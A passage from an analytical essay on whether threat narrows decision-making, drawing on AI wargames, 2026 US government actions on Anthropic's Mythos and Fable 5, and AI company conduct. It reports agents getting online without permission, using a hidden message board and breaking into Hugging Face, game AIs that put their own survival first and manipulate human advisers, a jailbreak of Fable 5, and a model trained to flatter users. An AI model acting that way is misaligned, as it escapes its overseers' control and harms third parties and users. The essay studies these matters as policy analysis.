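In Intelligence Rising, some players represent AI companies, so the game can show where the companies' actions differ from what they tell the government, which a committee of officials can only guess. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that the companies usually ended up racing each other. They stressed safety to governments but often gave it a lower priority internally. Governments made policy slowly, mostly in reaction to events, and were always catching up with the previous generation of technology.

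Several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time. The race then tended to split the players into national blocs, and the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Cooperation usually required a government to partner with companies or nationalize them. Even then, players deceived one another so often that agreements to slow down were hard to trust.

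That pattern offers some support for constriction of control, since governments took more control of AI as the race went on. But they did so to make cooperation possible, and nationalizing a program doesn't determine how many people advise on it. The companies' behavior fits restriction of information somewhat better, since they reassured officials about safety while working on something else. However, competition explains this behavior without rigid thinking.

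The evidence is also second-hand. In a structured interview, an outside specialist collected what the game's three senior facilitators remembered from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. The facilitators had watched many groups, so they could notice patterns that no single player would see. But one purpose of the game is to make people aware of catastrophic risks from AI, so the facilitators may remember the disastrous games best.

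#### The AI Futures Project's exercises

The nonprofit behind *AI 2027* runs exercises in which someone plays the AI. The AI researcher Steven Adler took that role in a game with about a dozen people. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, during which the AI became more capable. Adler rolled dice to determine the AI's values and got a system that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good. Other players took the roles of the US president and the president's chief of staff, and one man represented the entire AI safety community.

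The game has so few players that decision-making is narrow before anyone feels threatened. One player represents all safety researchers, who in reality disagree with one another, work for different employers and can go to the press separately. One person cannot reproduce that disagreement, and if the president's player stops listening to that person, the president no longer hears from any safety researchers.

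Another player took part in two versions of the game and saw opposite results. In one, a US government that was unusually competent and worried about AI led an international agreement to pause development, and the humans won easily. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil were too afraid of opposing the United States to support it. In the other, China was the competent and worried government, and the AIs won easily. China had less computing power and international influence than the United States, and little to offer it in a deal. The player thought China had been in a weak position from the start of the game, about nine months before superintelligence, while someone else thought it could have played more boldly.

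In the second version, AI advisers could also influence the people they advised. Once the AIs were capable enough, every important player needed their advice, and the AIs used disagreements among the humans to advance their own goals. Leaders in the *AI 2027* scenario similarly came to depend on information from systems with their own goals. The player was not sure that real AIs would be so persuasive. In the game, the AIs' influence depended partly on how persuasive the organizers had decided they would be.

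#### Rehearsals inside the companies

AI companies have begun running their own exercises. Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026) relays an Axios report that senior leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are rehearsing how the public and Washington might turn against them after an AI disaster. The disaster they have in mind is most likely a large cyberattack, perhaps one that knocks out banking or the internet. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster*, compares the rehearsals to the Pentagon's war games.

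The scenario's angry public is an outside threat, and the 1981 theory predicts that a group facing one will close ranks if it expects to prevail. Executives who practiced only for that might get better at defending the company but no better at listening when told that their own model was at fault. Whether they also rehearse an internal failure therefore matters a good deal for this question.

### Why games are weak evidence about narrowing

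Two hours is too short for some of the effects to appear. Players do not go without sleep for a week, lose trust in colleagues or tire of an adviser who keeps bringing bad news. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* draws on a longer exercise, a full day in spring 2025 that the Canadian think tank held with the government's Privy Council Office, but even a day leaves out most of what wears people down in a crisis.

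The players also have little to lose. If they choose badly, nobody dies and no company goes bankrupt. Threat-rigidity is supposed to start with a feeling of threat, so a wide-ranging discussion among relaxed people is weak evidence against it. Acting frightened would not solve this problem. The Intelligence Rising facilitators found that even Americans had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other, which suggests that people are not very good at imitating leaders unlike themselves.

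Organizers also decide how broad the discussion is. RAND deliberately invites people with different backgrounds, puts them all in one room and has a facilitator draw out their views. If players hear from a dozen people, it is because RAND set up the meeting that way, and they would have done so however frightened they were. In a real crisis, a president could choose not to invite half of those people.

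The small number of runs also limits what can be concluded. All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted to cooperate internationally, but even if 30 percent of such groups would refuse, there would be about a 24 percent chance of seeing no refusal in four runs. Adding players to each run would not help much, because people in the same room influence one another. For questions about how groups decide, the 119 Viral Uplift players are closer to ten observations than to 119.

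The games can reveal practical problems that nobody had noticed, such as a shutdown that the government cannot carry out. They can also show which beliefs lead people to favor which actions. Players do not need to be afraid for the games to do either. Girven describes the aim of RAND's series as preparedness, not prediction, so it would be unfair to fault the series for failing to predict behavior.

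### How to test for narrowing directly

A direct test would compare groups that face the same decision under different conditions. Suppose each group plays the leaders of an AI company who must decide by the end of the session whether a new model may continue doing research. Organizers would randomly assign groups to one of four versions:

| | Plenty of time | Little time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Low threat** | An ordinary review with a distant deadline | An ordinary review with a deadline in 40 minutes |
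| **High threat** | A rival may soon ruin the company, but the deadline is distant | A rival may soon ruin the company, and the deadline is in 40 minutes |

Simulations need to vary time pressure and threat separately because even calm leaders may consult fewer people when they are short of time. If groups consulted less only when short of time, threat-rigidity would not be the explanation, and faster ways to consult might solve much of the problem. Faster consultation would not be enough if groups consulted less under threat even when they had hours to spare.

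Players could question a safety researcher, an outside evaluator, a security officer or a government official, but each conversation should take several minutes and carry a small risk of a leak. One of these advisers would know a fact that ought to change the decision but would reveal it only if asked. Observers who did not know which version a group had played would count the sources it consulted and the options it discussed, and record who made the final choice. Each group would need a chief executive and several team heads who started with authority over some decisions, so that observers could see whether control had moved.

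Researchers would need a different measure to test whether threat makes groups fall back on familiar responses. Every group could first practice a standard plan for a misbehaving model, such as cutting its internet access and installing a patch. The plan would fit the later crisis in half the sessions, and in the other half it would make things worse in a way that a careful group could discover. Using the plan would be sensible when it fit, but if threatened groups used it more often than calm groups when it did not fit, that would be good evidence of rigidity.

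Organizers could also tell some groups that a rival was about to overtake them, others that their own model had a dangerous flaw, and others that they were about to win the race. Comparing the first two kinds of group would test the 1981 theory's distinction between outside threats and internal failures. Comparing the third kind of group with the others would show whether leaders consult more widely when they see an opportunity than when they see a threat.

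A test like this would need more groups than most game designers are used to, but not an unreasonable number. Suppose unthreatened groups consult six sources on average and threatened groups consult 4.5, with a standard deviation of two in each condition. With 28 groups per condition, researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is 56 groups in total, or 14 for each of the four versions in the table. For comparison, RAND ran 52 sessions in about a year. Testing the extra kinds of threat would require more groups, but teams of five would be large enough and easier to recruit than teams of 13.

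Facilitators would need some discipline to keep the sessions comparable, since they like to improve a game as they go. RAND made small changes to Robot Insurgency between runs, which is good practice for exploring a problem but would spoil an experiment. An AI opponent with fixed instructions might help. The Washington think tank CSIS used one in *Red Kraken*, where members of two congressional committees played the US government against an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

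Realistic stakes are the hardest part to create. Driskell and Salas told some of their naval students to expect tear gas, but few cabinet secretaries would agree to that. Organizers could tell players that their superiors would review their decisions, or offer a large prize that players would lose if they decided badly, and then ask afterward how threatened each player had felt. If the high-threat groups did not report feeling more threatened, a finding of no narrowing would be very weak evidence that threat does not narrow decision-making.

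## What the US government did as AI capabilities rose in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Mythos, a model that could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. US officials treated it as a serious threat. Over the next seven months, senior officials took over more decisions about frontier models, and the government published less about the models it tested. But officials also met often with AI companies and began reviewing models they had previously not reviewed, so only part of what they did looks like a narrowing of decision-making.

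None of this happened during a fast takeoff. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that the latest models were not a sudden jump in capability. In early 2025, for example, researchers predicted that the best score on a software engineering test would rise from about 60 percent to 87 percent within a year, and they were largely right.

The events of 2026 can show how officials behaved when a new AI capability alarmed them and they had days or weeks to respond, but not what the same officials would do if AI progressed ten times as fast. They also involve only one government, and many accounts of its meetings come from unnamed officials and company sources with an interest in how the events were portrayed.

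### Mythos reaches the White House

On April 7, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to a meeting at short notice. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), they wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and were protecting their systems. Kevin Hassett, who directs the president's National Economic Council, said on television that there was "definitely a sense of urgency."

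Hassett's remark suggests that officials felt threatened, but the meeting shows little narrowing of decision-making. Bessent and Powell shared information outside the government, though only with the biggest banks, and there is no sign that they took a decision away from anyone. Officials often call in bank chiefs during a financial scare, but the response also suited this case because the banks had to repair their own systems.

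Ten days later, Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic was then in court with the Pentagon, which had labeled it a supply-chain risk over its limits on military use of its models, and President Trump had told every agency to stop using them. A Trump adviser told Axios that the matter had gone up to Wiles so she could hear Amodei out and start to find a way forward (*Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw*).

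Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Wiles did not usually deal with day-to-day AI policy, so control had moved to more senior officials. But Wiles and Bessent were not restricting information, since they used the meeting to hear from a company that another part of the government was trying to shut out. Fear may not have been the main motive either, because one official told Axios that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's technology.

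### A sidelined agency and a canceled signing

By early May the administration was moving away from its light regulation of AI. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that White House officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on their early plans. The Commerce Department also announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

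The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had much less influence than its job would suggest. It protects civilian federal computer systems and helps essential services, such as power companies and water utilities, defend theirs. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* reported that CISA did not get the Mythos model when other agencies first did. Its acting director joined early calls about the model but had little effect on policy, one source said. Former officials said that under earlier presidents CISA would have helped the White House understand how the threat was changing.

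The White House was making policy on hacking with little help from CISA, the government's main civilian cyber agency. Most of the causes were older than Mythos, though the result looks like restriction of information. CISA was already weak when Mythos appeared. It had lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025 and had never replaced its chief AI officer. A source familiar with Trump's thinking said the president disliked the agency because its former director had said the 2020 election was secure. CISA's acting director has since told employees that it plans to hire more than 300 people, which would be surprising if the threat itself were pushing the agency aside.

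In May Trump also withdrew a draft executive order on AI and cybersecurity hours before a planned signing ceremony. *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier, 2026) cites the withdrawal as an example of "governance by phone call." It recounts reports that Bessent had pushed for the order but David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, persuaded the president to hold it back. Sacks reportedly argued that the companies were already cooperating and that the order might slow the United States in its race with China. Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, reportedly did not know in advance.

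One former adviser outweighed the officials who had prepared the policy, a clear case of a decision moving to very few people. But it is weak evidence that a sense of threat caused the shift, because the officials most worried about Mythos lost the argument. Fear of China may have played a part, but Sacks used it as a reason to leave existing arrangements alone.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed a revised order on June 2. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a process with several steps:

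1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark, a standard test of how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects military networks, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model."
3. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners.
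4. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

The process is voluntary, and the order rules out using it as authority to require a license. The final version gave reviewers less time than an earlier draft, which allowed up to 90 days, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

The order only partly concentrated control. The NSA director decides which models qualify, but must first consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Treasury, the NSA and CISA design the wider process, with advice from the Commerce Department. Authority over frontier models therefore moved from a civilian testing center toward the security agencies and Treasury, and much less clearly toward the president's own staff.

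Trump gave no reason in the order for classifying the benchmark, but several are plausible. A realistic hacking test might include working attacks or unpatched software flaws that criminals could use. If developers trained their models on published questions, the scores would no longer measure what the models could do without having seen the questions. A company that knew the exact threshold could also tune a model to score just below it. Good tests were also scarce. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported in July that models were outgrowing the tests then in use.

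These are good reasons to hide the questions, and perhaps the threshold, but much weaker reasons to hide how a review works or who takes part. They also don't prevent officials from showing the test to outside experts with security clearances. The order lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate."

#### The testing center stops publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while the government put the order into effect. The center, part of the Commerce Department, had become the federal government's main AI testing unit. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the Journal's account, which named Cairncross as one of the officials responsible. Officials were growing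 more concerned at the time that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

The account of the instruction comes from unnamed sources, but other evidence confirms that the center published much less afterward. In June, the Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to allow as much publication as possible (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). In November, the Associated Press reported that the center had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The halt was not total, since the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna quoted a July evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K3 by the center and its British counterpart in an August letter (Khanna, 2026).

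According to Gizmodo, the center would still evaluate models and work with other agencies. Officials may therefore have known as much as before, while Congress and outside researchers knew less. Publishing less restricts the government's own information only if outsiders would have found mistakes in the results. They might well have, since testing AI models is difficult and the center is small.

The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026) describes Khanna's complaint that the center no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Such findings would be of little use to someone planning a cyberattack, so fear of helping hackers does not explain everything that disappeared from publication.

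### The order to restrict Fable 5

The government made its fastest decision ten days after the executive order. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards, on June 9. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times beforehand and heard no objection. Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, or way around the safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on June 11 during a call with White House officials about another matter. By the next morning, at least five other companies had also called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

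Officials spent hours on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter imposing export controls. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirms that the letter barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees in the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To ensure compliance, the company switched off both models for every customer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

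This is the strongest case of narrowing in the period. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was acting at Trump's direction, so control was at the highest level of government. The officials heard from several companies, and one said that the government ran its own tests. But accounts of that day name officials and companies, and no independent experts.

At least one such expert, Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response was far out of proportion to it. She thought the researchers had asked Fable 5 the kinds of questions that people defending computer systems normally ask. Anthropic said that other public models could find the same flaws. Sy and Hudgins reported for PBS that dozens of researchers and technology workers had signed an open letter against the decision.

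According to Fortune (2026), Sacks justified the controls by saying that Amodei had refused to fix the problem, and senior officials described them as a last resort. Another official told Axios that other models did not pose as large a threat because they did not match Mythos. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also reports a worry that China could access the model and copy it.

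How well export controls suited the problem depends on which of these reasons mattered most. A ban on foreign users made some sense if officials were worried about China, although Anthropic said it already blocked users in hostile countries. Nationality was irrelevant to the jailbreak, which an American criminal could use too. Lutnick told Amodei that the goal was to take the models offline. Officials seem to have used export controls because they already had that power and had no procedure for recalling an AI model.

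#### Three weeks of meetings

Once the models were offline, the government consulted far more people. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) describes technical talks involving the testing center, the NSA, Treasury, the White House science office and the national cyber director. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. The testing center and the NSA judged the company's first changes inadequate, so Anthropic made more, and the heads of various agencies gradually approved them. One source said the government held "scores of meetings" and involved far more agencies than one would expect for a single technical problem. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

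Taking the models offline removed the deadline and much of the threat, so the sequence of events can't show whether officials had first kept decisions to a small group because they were short of time or because of the threat itself.

Anthropic's customers lost access for 18 days and then got it back, which shows that a hasty decision can leave time for a careful one if the first is reversible. That might not work so well in a fast takeoff, when rivals could pull far ahead in 18 days.

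The government handled the next major model, GPT-5.6, less abruptly. Officials began talking to OpenAI before the launch and held daily technical discussions with the company. At the government's request, OpenAI first released the model only to a small group of trusted partners, according to statements that the Center for American Progress quotes, and the administration approved a broad launch in early July. Officials again decided when a company could release its product, but this time they did not need an emergency order.

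### The framework and the trusted partners

Until the summer, developers chose who got early access to their most dangerous models. In July, CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for their choices. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relays that report and the White House's reply that participation was voluntary. The decisions would go through a new program called Gold Eagle, which Quartz (2026) describes as a centralized government body.

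This transferred a large amount of control from companies to the state. But it did not necessarily reduce the number of people making decisions, because a government program could involve more people than a company's own selection process did. Outsiders could not easily find out whether it did. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes uncertainty outside the administration about the program, even though membership had become highly desirable for large companies.

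The government finished the wider testing framework by its August 1 deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4, officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies, according to Forlini (2026), *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. They did not publish it, and companies without an invitation did not see it.

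The executive order had classified the benchmark but not the framework. When Axios asked about this, a White House official replied that the government did not have to broadcast everything that was unclassified. This did not explain why officials wanted to keep the framework private. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling."

Some of the framework's contents leaked. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* reports that it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose a "national security risk," but doesn't clearly define either term. A group of officials from different parts of the administration would conduct each review, with no single office in charge. During the review, the model would be kept in a secure environment with detailed records of who used it, and employees would have limited access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington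 is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes "employees" to mean the developer's own.

If Nolan is right, the rule would slow the feedback loop in a fast takeoff, because a company would have to wait 30 days before using its newest model to build a successor. But fewer of its staff would be able to study the model and notice if something was wrong.

The framework has mixed results on the test for restriction of information. Several competing companies saw it and had reasons to point out different flaws, but all of them had a commercial stake in the rules. Independent researchers, smaller developers and legislators had no comparable chance to comment, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) says that allies also lacked information. A month earlier, an Emirati official had told Axios for *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) that partners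 should help shape such controls rather than have the controls imposed on them.

The secrecy continued after the rush to meet the deadline was over. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that, after a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, the national cyber director's office refused to hand over important documents about the framework, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project. Because the secrecy lasted for months, a short emergency cannot explain it, though a continuing sense of threat might.

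### The testing center answers to the White House

In November the Associated Press reported that, according to two former officials, the testing center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. By then the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and it still had no permanent leader. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

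This appears to closely match constriction of control, since a technical agency now answered to the president's staff. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or play down the center's findings to please the AI industry. If so, the president would also receive worse information, because the people who were supposed to learn from the tests would be putting pressure on the testers.

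Caution is warranted because the two sources were anonymous, the arrangement was informal, and reporting to an office does not necessarily mean that the office makes the decisions. Some people thought closeness to the president could bring the center more influence and money. If so, the change that concentrated control might also let technical advice reach the president sooner.

The center had also been unstable before this. In April the administration removed its director, Collin Burns, after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned within months. A small agency with no permanent head would find it hard to resist the White House, even if no one there felt threatened.

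### What narrowing would not predict

Trump began his second term promising to regulate AI lightly, but after Mythos appeared, officials started to review models before release. This was a major change from their familiar response, which would have been to leave the companies alone. Amrith Ramkumar, who covers technology policy for The Wall Street Journal, told PBS that Mythos had changed all the administration's conversations about regulation.

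Many of the methods were old, however. Security agencies have long used classification, export controls and lists of approved partners, so a policy that is new for a president can still consist mostly of things the agencies already know how to do. A presidential memorandum is better evidence of new thinking. According to War on the Rocks, it ordered a national security test range for AI and standard methods for checking AI systems. The order for a test range suggests that officials were not content to rely on what they already knew.

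The government also talked to its main rival, China. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. According to Voice of America, Bessent said afterward that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, though no written statement from the talks included this. The talks are evidence against the idea that threatened leaders stop listening to outsiders. They are weaker evidence about constriction of control, since two presidents and their closest aides can negotiate without consulting many people at home.

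Officials also discussed AI policy in public. In August, Cairncross said at Black Hat, a large cybersecurity conference, that the administration wanted American open-source AI to become the world's preferred choice, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). His office withheld the testing framework but was willing to explain other parts of its policy in front of many people who could criticize it.

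### Other explanations

Earlier staff cuts best explain CISA's small role, but they do not explain why officials stopped the testing center from publishing or why they kept the framework private. Neither decision saved much work, because the center continued testing and the framework was already written.

This administration's usual style explains more. Influence over AI policy depended heavily on having Trump's confidence. Lutnick had reportedly been out of favor before the dispute over Fable 5 and was at the center of policy a week later. Frazier notes that the national cyber director's office has few powers of its own, so its influence depends on how close the director is to the president. A president who often makes decisions after a phone call might have restricted Fable 5 in the same way without feeling threatened. To separate the effects of style and threat, researchers would have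 to compare these decisions with the same officials' decisions on equally important but less frightening subjects.

The government's quarrel with Anthropic could also have made the Fable 5 order harsher. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute. The government also delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 without having a comparable quarrel with OpenAI, which gives his denial some support. But OpenAI got a request and Anthropic got a 90-minute deadline, so hostility may have affected how officials treated Anthropic even if they would have acted without it.

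Ordinary secrecy about cyber weapons is a strong explanation for the classified benchmark. A Semafor column argues that early knowledge of what AI models can do would help the government with attack and defense, and that any government would want to keep it private. Intelligence agencies kept hacking methods secret long before Mythos. The explanation is weaker for the unclassified framework, and weaker still for findings about Chinese propaganda.

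Rivalry between agencies fits many of the remaining facts. Cairncross thought Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Bessent and some White House officials thought Cairncross was acting too slowly. According to the Journal, some officials also believed the June order gave a new group work that the testing center was already doing. An agency trying to take over that work would have a reason to keep the center quiet. This resembles the bureau-politics that 't Hart, Rosenthal and Kouzmin described. But the rivalry can't be entirely separated from the threat, because Bessent and Cairncross also disagreed about how urgent the danger from AI was.

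## What AI developers did under pressure

AI companies face commercial threats, when a rival has a better product, and safety threats, when staff find that the company's own model is dangerous or has done something nobody intended. If the 1981 theory is right, commercial threats should usually unite a company and safety threats should usually divide it.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's actions up to December 2026 only partly fit that prediction. When Google overtook OpenAI, OpenAI's executives overruled some of their staff and returned to a training method that had caused problems before. When OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, OpenAI let in outside investigators and paused some of its training. But OpenAI's worst failure of communication came earlier, before its leaders knew they faced a threat.

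### Code red at Google and OpenAI

Google declared a "code red" after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, because its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, thought the chatbot could threaten Google's search business. Google had its own chatbot, but Goldman reports in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (2025) that Pichai later said it "still had a lot of issues" and that Google would probably have launched it a few months later.

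*Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reports that Google merged its two AI divisions, DeepMind and Google Brain, in 2023 and put Demis Hassabis in charge. The merger concentrated control, but it does not show how many people Hassabis consulted. The response as a whole was unusual for Google, which had held back its chatbot but was putting AI answers into its search engine by 2024. Some early answers were embarrassing, including advice to put glue on pizza, but they appeared more than a year after the alarm, so they are weak evidence that panic was to blame.

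Three years later the positions had reversed, with Google's Gemini 3 overtaking OpenAI's models on a popular leaderboard. On December 1, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a code red in a memo to staff. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Low (2025) reposts in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, Altman wanted to pause side projects such as the Sora video generator for eight weeks and concentrate on ChatGPT. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* lists other delayed work, including advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant.

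The memo favored one side of an old dispute at OpenAI. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's products, and Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, had wanted to put more resources into ChatGPT, while researchers prioritized more advanced systems. Executives also overruled some employees who had asked to postpone the next model, GPT-5.2, to improve it.

These decisions look like constriction of control, but they could also be routine, since settling disputes between departments is part of a chief executive's job. Altman was also already powerful before Google's advance. He had returned to the company within days of the board's attempt to remove him in 2023. To show that the threat changed anything, we would need a record of how often executives had overruled similar requests before it.

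#### The return to user signals

Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals," meaning users' reactions to its answers, such as one-click ratings and choices between two replies. OpenAI had relied heavily on these signals to train an earlier model, GPT-4o, despite warnings from some staff that overusing them could make the model unsafe. GPT-4o became very popular, but it also flattered its users. Families of people who became delusional or died by suicide have sued OpenAI.

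Of the commercial cases, this is the closest match to a familiar response. Under threat, OpenAI returned to a method that it knew would attract users and that had already done harm. The method also relied on narrow information, since the millions of people who supplied it reported only which answer they liked. A psychiatrist reading the same conversation might see signs of illness that the user's approval would not reveal.

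OpenAI disputes that it was repeating a mistake. The Journal reported that Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects, and a spokeswoman said the company balanced user feedback with expert review and extensive testing. The method may also have suited the commercial problem, since it had previously produced a large rise in daily use.

#### Signs of an ordinary response

Code reds were routine at OpenAI. Its research chief, Mark Chen, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company used them to focus effort on one topic. It had declared earlier ones in response to the Chinese developer DeepSeek and to Anthropic's Claude. Using a routine response was reasonable here because a rival's better product was a familiar problem.

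Staff apparently did not panic. One employee told Kahn and colleagues that staff were focused and that the company had been getting distracted before. A former researcher found Altman's openness about the threat from Google remarkable. That openness counts against narrowing under the test for restriction of information, because the chief executive shared bad news with the whole company instead of only a few executives.

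Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, reports that OpenAI had been developing GPT-5.2 for many months and that outside customers had tested it for several weeks, starting before the code red. OpenAI therefore did not put the model together in a rush after the memo. Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* reports that Altman later said Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT less than he had feared and that he expected to end the code red by January.

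None of this shows that competition shortened safety testing. The employees whom executives overruled wanted to make GPT-5.2 better, but not necessarily safer, and Simo said that OpenAI released models only when it was confident that staff had followed its safety protocols. The evidence that competition increased secrecy is equally weak. An OpenAI research executive declined to tell reporters which training methods had improved the model, but companies kept such methods secret long before this code red. To show a change, researchers would need to know how many days safety testers had with successive models, or how many research papers the company approved and blocked before and after the threat.

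### Why Anthropic held back Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos model to selected organizations, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, through Project Glasswing instead of selling it to everyone. Anthropic's policy chief, Jack Clark, said the aim was to let important organizations find weaknesses in their software (Boak and O'Brien, 2026, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*). Clark expected other companies to have similar models within months, and Chinese developers to release models with the same abilities for anyone to download within another year to year and a half.

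The decision is evidence against restriction of information. Anthropic shared Mythos, its most sensitive product, with direct competitors, Britain's AI Security Institute evaluated it, and the company discussed its models with the European Union. These organizations could tell Anthropic what it had missed about Mythos. The decision also departed from the industry's usual practice of selling a better model widely. When Anthropic released the safer Fable 5 in June, its product chief, Dianne Penn, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

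But Anthropic chose those partners itself, and many of them were large companies with an interest in early access. Some industry experts suspected that the warnings about Mythos were a marketing ploy, though David Sacks, a frequent critic of Anthropic, thought this warning was mostly genuine.

Clark explained why Anthropic restricted the model, but not how it reached the decision. Three executives might have made it in an afternoon, or staff might have debated it for a month, and either process could have led to the same list of partners. The case is therefore decent evidence about whom Anthropic consulted afterward, but almost none about who held control.

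### The warnings that OpenAI's leaders missed

The Hugging Face incident gives a much fuller view of decisions inside a company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report describe what staff knew and did at each stage.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | One team saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting onto the internet without permission | The knowledge did not reach the leaders who later handled the July 5 incident |
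| June 27 | Security responders traced suspicious network activity to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| July 5–7 | Responders found that someone or something had taken over an internal software service | Staff rebuilt the service, blocked the known weaknesses and restarted the tests |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
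| July 19–21 | An alert led staff to evidence that OpenAI's own agents were responsible | OpenAI stopped the tests, told Hugging Face and disclosed its role publicly |

In June, control was, if anything, too low in the hierarchy. On-call staff made a consequential judgment, much as junior people did in the cases that 't Hart, Rosenthal and Kouzmin collected. By July 5, different people at OpenAI knew different parts of the story, but the leaders in charge did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded faster to some early signals.

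Staff treated the problem as an ordinary security fault and repaired it on July 5 and 6, which looks like a familiar response to a problem it didn't fit. They restarted the tests on July 7, and within a week the agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI has since concluded that such behavior does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognizing it can take several kinds of specialist.

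Two of the effects that threat-rigidity theory predicts, poor circulation of information and a familiar response, appeared without much sign that people felt threatened. The theory therefore explains the failure poorly, but a similar failure would still be worrying in a takeoff. About 46 days passed between the first signs in late May and the break-in on July 11. If AI progress were ten times as fast, the same delay would cover about fifteen months of progress at today's pace.

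#### After the alarm

Once OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, it consulted far more people. It disclosed its role a day after finding the connection, before it fully understood what had happened. OpenAI (2026) said it was regularly briefing its board's safety committee and accepting slower research in exchange for stricter controls. Teams from across the company reported to executives, and the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike checked their findings.

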